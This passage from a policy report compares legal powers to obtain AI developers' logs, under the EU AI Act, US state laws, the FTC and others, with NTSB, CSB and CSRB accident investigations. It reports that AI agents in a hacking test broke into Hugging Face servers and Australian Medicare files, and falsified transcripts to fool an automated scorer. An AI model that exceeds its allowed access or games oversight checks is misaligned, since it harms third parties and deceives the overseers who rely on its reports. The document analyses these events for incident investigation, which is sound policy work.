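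Gujarat's regulator required audits, so plants couldn't avoid them by refusing to cooperate. An AI developer that can refuse its assigned evaluator still has the final choice of who evaluates it. Copying the experiment's rules for choosing auditors would therefore require a legal duty to admit the assigned evaluator, or at least a commitment to do so that the developer couldn't easily withdraw.

### What a legal access right would change

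Investigators with a legal right to the records could extend the scope of their inquiry when the evidence pointed to an earlier date or another model, and a developer couldn't end their work by not inviting them back. If the law also covered testimony, investigators could choose whom to interview. An employee responding to a legal demand might also be better protected from dismissal than one who approached an assessor informally, but only if the law provided that protection.

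The effect on the other questions would depend on who held the right of access. If a public body held it, as current proposals envisage, the developer would no longer choose the investigators, but whoever did could have interests of their own to protect. Investigators would also need explicit permission to publish, because a law could give them every transcript and still let the developer keep the most important passages out of the report.

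Investigators who have a right to logs still need money to read them. The Hugging Face investigators relied on free use of OpenAI's models. A body with strong powers but a small budget might have to accept similar help from the company it was investigating, or leave most of the records unread.

It would still need the developer's engineers to explain how they assembled a dataset, what an internal label means or why a monitor produced no alert. A legal order can require an engineer to answer those questions, but it is much less likely to get the engineer to mention a relevant log that the investigators don't know exists.

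## What can authorities demand from developers under the laws in force?

Some public authorities can demand information from an AI developer without an invitation. The European Commission has the strongest such powers. It has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, when METR and Redwood were still investigating the Hugging Face attack. Several American states require developers to report certain incidents, but the resulting reports are mostly short summaries.

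### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, and for the general-purpose models inside them, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's duties for systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, such as safety components of regulated products and systems used in education or the courts.

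These high-risk rules contain the Act's express right to automatically generated logs. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute notes that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Under Article 21, an authority can demand access to the provider's logs if it gives its reasons. Article 74 also gives authorities access to the documentation, the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

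Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if somebody has died or critical infrastructure has failed. They must then investigate it, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This is close to a duty to preserve evidence, although it protects the system more clearly than the logs.

Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic kept ordinary customer records in 2025, but the logs may not be full transcripts. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a provider could argue that it need only keep a list of actions, not the chain of thought.

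These provisions are of little use yet, because in July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product-safety laws. Systems in the first group that are already on the market by December 2027 are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Companies update AI products often, so for many systems the exemption may not last long.

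Even after those dates, many agents will fall outside the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A general coding assistant doesn't clearly fit any of the listed categories, and neither do agents that a developer runs in its own cybersecurity tests.

### Information requests and evaluations for frontier models

The EU's rules for frontier models are already in force. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for developers' staff, they bind any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can grant a waiver. The law firm Freshfields notes that Article 55 requires these companies to report serious incidents to the Office, separately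 from the Article 73 duty for high-risk systems.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information" it needs to judge whether the company is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as the first of three escalating powers, followed by evaluating the model and then ordering changes or restricting its sale. Before 2 August, the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. The Commission made its first binding requests later that month.

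Article 91 doesn't mention logs, but its wording seems broad enough to include them. The Commission can hardly check a developer's account of what caused an incident without seeing some transcripts. The harder problem is that each request must specify the information required, so officials who don't know that agents were using a message board can't ask for every transcript that mentions it. The developer's staff would also run the search, so the Commission would still be relying on data the developer supplied.

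Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A company would risk a fine if it answered a request for everything with a set as partial as the first one METR and Redwood received.

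If the information isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, also lets it evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office doesn't need to suspect that anybody has broken a rule to investigate these risks. It has to consult a board of national representatives before any evaluation.

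Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, evaluators may get access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. Their access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees, and the Commission can order the company to switch off any logging that would let the company monitor them. As written, these powers go well beyond the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September.

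An investigator could use these powers to rerun a model under different instructions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear whether evaluators could also search old logs, because the regulation doesn't mention records of past activity. Access to the hosting infrastructure or to an employee's tools might well include the log store, but the access has to suit the objectives of the evaluation. A developer could argue that evaluators are testing what the model can do now and don't need transcripts from an incident months earlier.

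The regulation also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. The Commission must consider any contract they have had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, as well as any shared personnel or resources. Accenture would have trouble meeting these criteria because Anthropic pays it, and the Commission would also have to weigh METR's agreements with developers and its free use of OpenAI's models. A strict reading could exclude most of the people who have investigated an AI incident from inside a developer.

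The Act may not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by Kodama and Chen, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face case ran on such a model. According to a European Commission FAQ, a company must notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission does hear about some models early. But OpenAI could still reasonably argue that its research model was outside the Act when the attack happened. The Commission would have a stronger case that the Act covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

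### Inspections of developers' own products

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but gave the AI Office new powers that come closer to a right to raw logs. According to *Article 75*, in the European Commission's edition, they cover AI systems developed by the same company or group as the underlying model. ChatGPT and Claude are examples, though there are exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. The powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

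A copy of the new article, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, shows how far they go. The Office can inspect a company remotely or in person. Its officials can:

- enter business premises in the EU;
- examine data relevant to their work, whatever it is stored on;
- take copies of records;
- question staff and record the answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

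If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help carry it out, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive but can't question whether the inspection is needed. The Office can also order a company to retain data and documents. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office can impose periodic penalty payments, which build up while a company fails to comply.

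EU authorities can therefore obtain logs for other systems as well as high-risk ones. The express right to logs covers only high-risk systems, but a power to copy data and records surely includes logs. The retention order is particularly useful because it could stop a routine deletion while lawyers argue about access, provided the Office hears about the incident before the deletion date.

The Office can examine only material relevant to supervising and enforcing the Act. Until December 2027, few of the Act's rules apply to general-purpose agents, and most of those ban certain uses or require telling people that they are dealing with AI. The Act also largely excludes testing and development before a product goes on the market, and most of the known incidents of 2026 began in tests. The Office's power to enter premises ends at the EU's borders, so it would need to inspect servers in the United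 States remotely.

The Office can also be slow to start. A national authority that suspects a product like ChatGPT has broken the rules can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. METR and Redwood finished their investigation in four weeks. Once the high-risk rules apply, a national authority that lacks information about the underlying model can ask the Office to obtain it. The Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

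### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves the timing and content of incident reports vague. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among those that have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance in another way and may face more requests for information.

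A company that signed must send its first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, or 15 days of serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis.

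The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that companies can leave gaps in the first report if they record that the information is missing, which seems sensible when they have two days to write it. The firm also lists cyberattacks among the incidents with a five-day deadline, which would suggest that the Hugging Face breach was reportable. OpenAI had identified its own models as responsible by 21 July, so its first report would have been due by about 26 July, a week before the Commission could start fining companies for missing the deadline. OpenAI could reply, as before, that most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

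The Code also requires companies to keep records of serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, companies must keep all related documentation for at least five years. That presumably includes transcripts the company used in its root-cause analysis, but probably not those its search missed, which an outside investigator would most want to see.

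In November 2025, three months after the companies were first supposed to follow the Code, the institute found no public information about a framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents, though they may have had internal procedures. The institute also describes Chinese rules that require providers of synthetic media to remove illegal content, preserve records and report to the internet regulator. Those rules target what users see, so they would do little to help investigators explain why an agent broke into a server.

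### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 is the main American law in force on frontier AI. According to Kodama and Chen, it covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter general deadline of 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

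All three laws use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the Hugging Face breach. Three of the four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, so they don't cover the breach. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

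Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the condition about the test, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach.

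Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. The falsified transcripts that METR and Redwood found were meant to fool the automated scorer, one of OpenAI's checks on the agents' work. But the investigators learned of them only in mid-August, and a 15-day deadline that began on 21 July would have expired on 5 August. Arnold and Llerena mainly object to the definition because the law requires a company to have this sort of information before a report is due, whereas they think a report should produce it.

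An investigator would learn little from the incident reports these laws require. According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. They list questions that such a report could leave open, including how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. They argue that authorities often won't know what to ask until after a serious event, and will need investigative powers to get the answers. The state laws give authorities no special power to demand transcripts, and developers have no general duty to keep them.

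California gets some information about models that developers use only internally, which the EU has more trouble reaching. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state again gets only summaries, and Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what a state can do with them. An agency could therefore learn something important about an unreleased model but be unable to tell federal officials.

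A large developer that fails to report an incident in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. The penalty might still encourage reporting, because a company that hid an incident would also risk its reputation, but it does not help an investigator who already has the report get the logs.

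SB 53 may help investigators more by protecting employees. Kodama and Chen explain that employers can't retaliate against staff responsible for managing risk who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law also protects reports to certain colleagues, but not to private evaluators. An engineer who told METR about a missing set of logs would therefore have to look for protection elsewhere, even if the law might have covered the same report to the attorney general.

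### Subpoenas and lawsuits

American authorities can also use powers that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

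These demands could cover logs, as long as they are relevant to a possible violation. For example, OpenAI stated that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack. If the FTC suspected that the statement had misled customers, it could demand the records needed to check the claim. It would have less reason to ask how training had produced the agents' behaviour, since a company doesn't deceive consumers merely by having a model that behaves badly in a test.

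Another FTC power, Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, is better suited to explaining incidents. It lets the agency order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing, and publish what it learns without revealing trade secrets. But the FTC is a consumer protection and competition agency, and it would need to bring in people who can read agents' transcripts. These studies have also tended to take years.

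Congress can demand documents and testimony too. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios. A senator's letter has no legal force by itself, but a committee can issue a subpoena and, if the company defies it, go to court or refer the matter to prosecutors. Committees usually seek testimony and internal emails, which could show what managers knew about the earlier warnings, but they are less well equipped to analyse a thousand long transcripts.

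State attorneys general can issue subpoenas when they investigate possible violations of state law, and they can sue, as California's has sued OpenAI. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. Both must also preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can punish a party that destroys it. This duty is probably the closest American law now comes to requiring developers to preserve AI logs, and it could cover many of the 80 incidents that California alleges.

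Litigation is a poor way to explain an incident quickly, though. A case can take years, courts often keep trade secrets sealed, and the parties may settle before anyone publishes the evidence. OpenAI's lawyers would also have a strong incentive to interpret each request narrowly. The attorney general needs to prove what OpenAI did wrong, which may not require explaining why the agents behaved as they did.

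### The United Kingdom and Australia

No UK law requires frontier developers to report incidents or give access to their logs, so the AI Security Institute relies on agreements with them. The institute has no power to demand the training records that would help explain what agents did in its own tests. The UK's data-protection regulator can order a company to hand over information, but only to check how it handles personal data.

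No such duty applied when an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government didn't learn of the intrusion until September. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a serious breach, but places no matching duty on the developer whose agent got in. An intrusion that the agency doesn't notice can therefore go unreported.

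An Australian inquiry's power to compel evidence depends on the statute behind it. A review by a government department can only ask OpenAI to cooperate. The privacy commissioner can order people to produce documents and answer questions under oath, and a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, can do the same on a much wider range of subjects. Australian privacy law applies to foreign companies that do business in the country. But if OpenAI refused, an order for records or for testimony from engineers in California would be hard to enforce, although a company that wants to keep its Australian customers has good reason to comply.

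The three-month delay may have done more damage than any gap in these powers. An order issued in September could secure the June transcripts only if OpenAI still had them. Without the transcripts, investigators might be able to tell from the government's own server logs which files the agent opened, but not why it opened them.

### Enforcing a law and explaining an incident

All these authorities except the AI Security Institute have some power to compel, but explaining AI incidents is not the main job of any of them. A regulator that enforces a law investigates whether a company broke it. Once it has enough evidence to prove a violation or rule one out, it can close the case. An incident analysis body would want to keep investigating either way, because an incident in which no rule was broken may be the best evidence that the rules need to change.

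The difference also affects which records they can get. The Commission can request information it needs to assess compliance, but an agent's reasoning may be irrelevant to compliance even when it is essential for finding the cause. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an analysis body in another country, or one studying failures that the Act doesn't regulate, couldn't count on seeing the material. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act does allow the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

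Developers are also likely to treat the two kinds of investigator differently. A company that could lose 3% of its turnover will have its lawyers check every answer, which may make the answers more accurate but the engineers less forthcoming.

The AI Office could overcome some of these problems. It can investigate systemic risks without suspecting a violation, it can bring in outside experts, and its access to models could be deeper than any METR has had. If it used that power after a major incident and published the results, it would do much of an analysis body's work. But the Act doesn't require it to do so, and confidentiality rules could keep much of the evidence out of what it publishes.

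| Law or authority | What must developers report, and when? | Which records must they keep? | What can an authority demand? | What happens on refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Logs, documentation, training data and sometimes source code | Fines |
| AI Act, frontier models | Serious incidents, without undue delay; within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Incident documentation, for five years under the Code | Information needed to assess compliance; access to the model | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
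| AI Act, developers' own products | No separate duty unless the system is high-risk | Whatever the AI Office orders them to retain | Inspections, copies of data and records, answers from staff | Fines, periodic penalties and police help with inspections |
| California, New York and Illinois | Critical safety incidents; within 15 days in California and, from 2027, 72 hours in New York | No general duty to keep activity logs | Mainly short reports and summaries | In California, up to $1 million per violation for failing to report |
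| FTC, Congress and state attorneys general | Nothing specific to AI incidents | Relevant evidence, once they expect a lawsuit | Documents and testimony within each body's remit | Court enforcement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only what they have agreed to | Only what they have agreed to | Nothing by law | No penalty |
| Australia | No general duty on the developer of an agent | No specific duty to keep agents' logs | Documents and testimony, if the inquiry has statutory powers | Penalties, which are hard to enforce abroad |

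## How do accident investigators in other industries get evidence, and how fast?

The authorities that can already demand records from AI developers mostly exist to enforce laws. The United States also has bodies whose main job is to explain accidents, and three of them show how legal power affects investigators' access to evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has broad powers over transport companies and manufacturers. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can also compel evidence, but one company resisted it in court for years. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) had no power to compel evidence, but it still produced a harsh report on Microsoft.

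### What the NTSB can demand

Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies*, NTSB staff can enter the site of a transport accident, "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation", and inspect any related record, including electronic ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), they can also copy records of any date, take them away if necessary, and question anyone with relevant knowledge. With a similar rule on dates, METR and Redwood could have gone back to the message boards that OpenAI's agents were using in May.

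In May 2024 Congress widened these powers. The NTSB can now require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recorded information about an accident, along with whatever the NTSB needs to read and interpret it. It can also demand design data to run its own physics simulations. That power is probably the closest equivalent in American accident law to a right to rerun an AI model, though an investigator would need the model itself and not only its specifications.

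If a company refuses, the NTSB can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it, and a company that defies the court can be held in contempt. Until a court gets involved, a company risks fairly little by refusing. The U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for offences such as disturbing protected wreckage, but not for refusing to produce records. Knowingly hiding part of a crashed aircraft can lead to ten years in prison. An AI law that copied these penalties would mainly protect physical evidence, but nearly all the evidence of an AI incident is in records. Prosecutors could still use the general laws against falsifying records, as they did with Cruise.

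An aircraft's operator must preserve evidence after any reportable accident or serious incident, without waiting for an order. It has to keep the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings, and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes or releases them, and its internal documents about the accident until the NTSB says otherwise. A similar rule for AI would cover staff messages about the response to a break-in as well as the agents' transcripts.

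The NTSB also has more control over what it publishes than METR and Redwood had. It can disclose a company's confidential information when necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its conclusion about the cause. It must first give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment, but the NTSB makes the decision even if the company objects. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI decided which non-public information to redact.

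### Why the NTSB still needs the companies

According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, some 2,000 of them in aviation. To handle this caseload, it invites companies and other organisations to join investigations as "parties". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, takes part automatically, but no one else has a right to be a party.

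A party to an NTSB investigation must have been involved in the accident in some way, for example by making the aircraft, and must be able to supply technical experts. These experts work in groups under an NTSB investigator, who writes a factual report for the parties to check. The parties take no part in the analysis that follows, but they can submit their own view of the cause, which the NTSB publishes. The NTSB's members discuss the final report at a public meeting, where the parties can't intervene.

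Under the terms, each company's representatives must follow the NTSB's instructions, and they can't hold legal positions or represent insurers or claimants. Where practicable, they also can't have been directly involved in the accident. A company that withholds information can lose its place in the investigation. A company that reviews the accident internally must tell the NTSB and hand over the findings. OpenAI, by contrast, published its own report on the Hugging Face attack without first showing it to the outside investigators.

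The NTSB also chooses its own witnesses without needing their employer's approval, whereas OpenAI selects the employees that Apollo can interview. An NTSB witness can bring one representative, who may be a lawyer but can't argue for the employer's interests. Engineers may still worry that speaking to investigators will put their jobs at risk.

A weakness of the party system is that a party can withhold evidence. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, Boeing, which had built the aircraft and was a party to the investigation, told the NTSB that it had no studies on whether vapour in the fuel tank could have ignited. It later emerged that Boeing had withheld a study of this problem in military versions of the same aircraft. The NTSB had subpoena power throughout, but it couldn't demand a specific study it didn't know existed.

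The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reviewed the system for the NTSB in 2000. It concluded that companies could provide essential information unavailable elsewhere, but that their conflicts of interest could sometimes threaten an investigation's integrity. RAND recommended using more independent experts from universities and government laboratories. More than a decade later, the NTSB still relied heavily on parties.

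A similar system for AI would also let investigators bring in organisations whose interests conflict with the developer's. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI and Hugging Face could both have been parties. Hugging Face's engineers could then have checked OpenAI's account of what the agents did on their servers before anyone published it.

### Reports that can't be used in damages suits

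The law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages, because companies might cooperate less if the reports helped people sue them. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a federal court struck both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

This partly answers McGregor's worry that an honest account of a failure would help a plaintiff's lawyer. The bar covers the report in which the NTSB determines the cause, but eCFR's *Definitions* distinguishes that report from the factual report that an investigator prepares. A plaintiff may therefore be able to use the facts, though not the NTSB's conclusions. The bar also doesn't stop a plaintiff from seeking the company's original records through the court.

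A similar rule for AI would stop a plaintiff from showing a jury the investigators' conclusion that a training method had made an agent dangerous. It wouldn't prevent fines from a regulator or necessarily keep the agent's transcript out of court, and the transcript could be more damaging than the conclusion. Developers would have less to fear from helping an investigator, but they would still have good reason to involve lawyers.

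### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole in the plane's side. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening for an optional exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

Investigators used physical evidence to explain the immediate failure. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that four bolts should have stopped the plug from moving upwards. Investigators recovered the plug and found none of the damage around the bolt holes that they would have expected if the bolts had been in place. They concluded that the bolts were missing before the plug came loose.

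To find out why, the NTSB needed Boeing's records. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace five faulty rivets. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" for this work, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and required an inspection afterwards. Boeing searched its systems and found no evidence that anyone had created one, so the NTSB could not have obtained it by subpoena.

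Security cameras might have shown who did the work, but Boeing kept its footage for only 30 days. Somebody closed the plug on 19 September, 108 days before the accident, so the footage was gone more than two months before the accident happened. A duty to preserve evidence from the moment of the accident would not have saved it. Anthropic's 30-day default for keeping customer records in 2025 could leave a similar gap.

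Investigators had to reconstruct the work from emails, text messages, photographs, timecards and employees' entry-badge logs. These showed that the plug was open by late morning on 18 September and still open at 5:09 p.m. the next day. A photograph sent at about 6:39 that evening, in a text conversation about refitting the cabin, showed the plug closed, with bolts missing from the three places that were visible. Someone had therefore closed the plug during that period of about an hour and a half, when none of Boeing's door specialists was on duty.

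The NTSB interviewed 17 people from Boeing's production line and received written statements from others, but none said they knew who had opened the plug or who had last closed it. In March 2024, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that Boeing still hadn't supplied the names of the workers on its door team. Boeing said it had provided some names early on, and it then sent the full list. Homendy later warned that the attention on individual workers could discourage them from talking to investigators, a problem that the legal power to obtain names doesn't solve.

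The two sides clashed again that June, when a Boeing executive told reporters that the company knew which team had closed the plug. The NTSB hadn't approved the briefing, and its interviews hadn't established who closed it. Two days later, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were producing. This was much faster than going to court, but it carried some risk because the NTSB still needed Boeing's help.

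Boeing's help had been substantial. Its engineers used data from the aircraft's recorders to estimate the forces on the plug during earlier flights, and worked out what would happen with different combinations of bolts missing. The NTSB tested the matching plug from the other side of the same aircraft. That plug stayed in place after its bolts were removed, and two people had to pull upwards with an estimated force of more than 150 pounds to move it. This result helped explain how the aircraft could have made 154 flights before the accident.

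The missing removal record didn't prevent a root-cause analysis either. The NTSB found that Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions about when a record was necessary. Workers had struggled to follow them for at least ten years. The only door-team member experienced enough to open the plug was on leave, and Boeing had no structured programme for training the others. The NTSB also blamed weak FAA oversight and made 19 new recommendations to the FAA and Boeing.

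Investigating why an AI log is missing could reveal similar management failures, such as a poor retention policy or an unmonitored test. Reconstructing the agent's reasoning would be harder. In the Boeing case, photographs and badge logs could partly replace the missing record, but a deleted chain of thought may have no substitute.

The accident also showed that preservation duties can fail. The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and the airline's manual told crews to switch it off after an accident by pulling a circuit breaker, but nobody did so in time. The surviving audio began about 80 minutes after the plug came off, more than an hour after the aircraft had landed, so investigators lost the recording of the emergency.

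The NTSB lists more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered because a cockpit recorder had overwritten the relevant audio. In 2002 it asked the FAA to require airlines to switch recorders off promptly after an incident, and in 2018 it recommended recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. Congress required the longer recorders in May 2024, but gave airlines six years to install them in existing aircraft. An AI developer could extend its log retention period much more cheaply than an airline can refit a fleet.

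### Transocean's challenge to the Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents involving hazardous chemicals, such as explosions at refineries. Like the NTSB, it can inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and plaintiffs can't use its conclusions in damages suits. When the CSB investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a company disputed the agency's powers.

Transocean's drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 while working on a well for BP, killing eleven workers. The CSB began subpoenaing documents and answers from Transocean in late 2010. Transocean refused to comply fully, and in 2011 the government asked a federal court in Houston to enforce the subpoenas.

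Transocean argued that the CSB had no authority to investigate the accident. The law let the CSB investigate accidental releases from a "stationary source", and Transocean said that a floating rig, which could move between wells, was a vessel. It also relied on an exception for marine oil spills that the NTSB could investigate. If either argument had succeeded, the CSB couldn't have forced Transocean to hand over the documents, however important they were.

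The district court ruled for the CSB in March 2013, and Transocean appealed. On 18 September 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the rig was stationary at the time because it was connected to the well and holding its position over it. The dissenting judge thought that Congress hadn't given the CSB authority over such a rig. The appeals court's decision came nearly four years after the CSB's first demands.

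The CSB published the first two volumes of its report in June 2014, before the appeal ended, and the last two in April 2016. So the dispute didn't stop all work, and it can't explain the whole six years. The CSB was a small agency with several overdue investigations, and a government inspector had criticised it in 2013 for taking too long to finish them.

A presidential commission investigated the same disaster much faster, publishing its final report in January 2011, less than nine months after the explosion. Congress never gave it subpoena power, but BP and the other companies were under enormous public pressure to cooperate, and the commission could draw on evidence from other investigations, including a joint government inquiry that did have subpoena power. A voluntary inquiry can therefore be fast when companies are under such pressure, but an AI developer might feel much less of it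 over an incident that few people had heard of.

AI developers could raise objections much like Transocean's, for example that a law doesn't cover unreleased models or that a failed test isn't an "incident". If an access right leaves such questions open, companies would be more likely to fight it in court when they have the most to lose. Even a company that expected to lose the case might find the delay useful, especially if its logs were due to be deleted soon and no preservation order applied.

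### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) had no power to make anyone hand over evidence, so it relied on companies to answer its questions voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, following an executive order, as a panel of government officials and private experts to review major cyber incidents.

In 2023 the US Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed an attack on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them create login tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine.

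The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff received an alert that they had designed themselves, based on a log of which emails people had opened. Microsoft provided this log only to customers with more expensive licences, which the department had. Microsoft began investigating after the department reported the problem, and later agreed to make more logs available to customers at no extra charge. The hackers had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

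The State Department had enough information to notice the break-in, but it couldn't tell how the hackers had got the key, because any evidence of that was at Microsoft.

Microsoft couldn't establish how the hackers got the key either. In September 2023 it said the key had probably ended up in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. The hackers had supposedly found the file after breaking into an engineer's account. Microsoft said it no longer had the logs to prove the theft, because of its retention policies. It turned out that Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key.

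Microsoft told the CSRB in November 2023 that its published explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions from the CSRB. The CSRB reported the following month that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. A subpoena might have produced the correction sooner, but it couldn't have recovered the missing logs.

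The CSRB got a lot of evidence by asking for it. It said that Microsoft had cooperated fully, and it also gathered evidence from other companies, security experts and government agencies. It compared Microsoft's security practices with those of other large cloud providers and, despite the company's cooperation, concluded that the attack had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. However, Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, since the US government was a major customer and one of the victims.

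The CSRB's independence was less secure than its report suggested. Although Microsoft couldn't have ended the review of its own failures, the government could easily end the board itself. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB's, while the CSRB was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies and before it had published its findings.

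### How long investigations take

The table below shows how many days after each event investigators published their first and final reports. The Microsoft count starts when the State Department detected the intrusion, and the OpenAI count starts on 13 July 2026, when Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents.

| Investigation | Could it compel evidence? | Days to first report | Days to final report |
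|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, Boeing door plug | Yes | 32 | 536 |
| CSB, Deepwater Horizon | Yes, but Transocean disputed it | About 1,500 | About 2,180 |
| Presidential commission, Deepwater Horizon | No | 266 | 266 |
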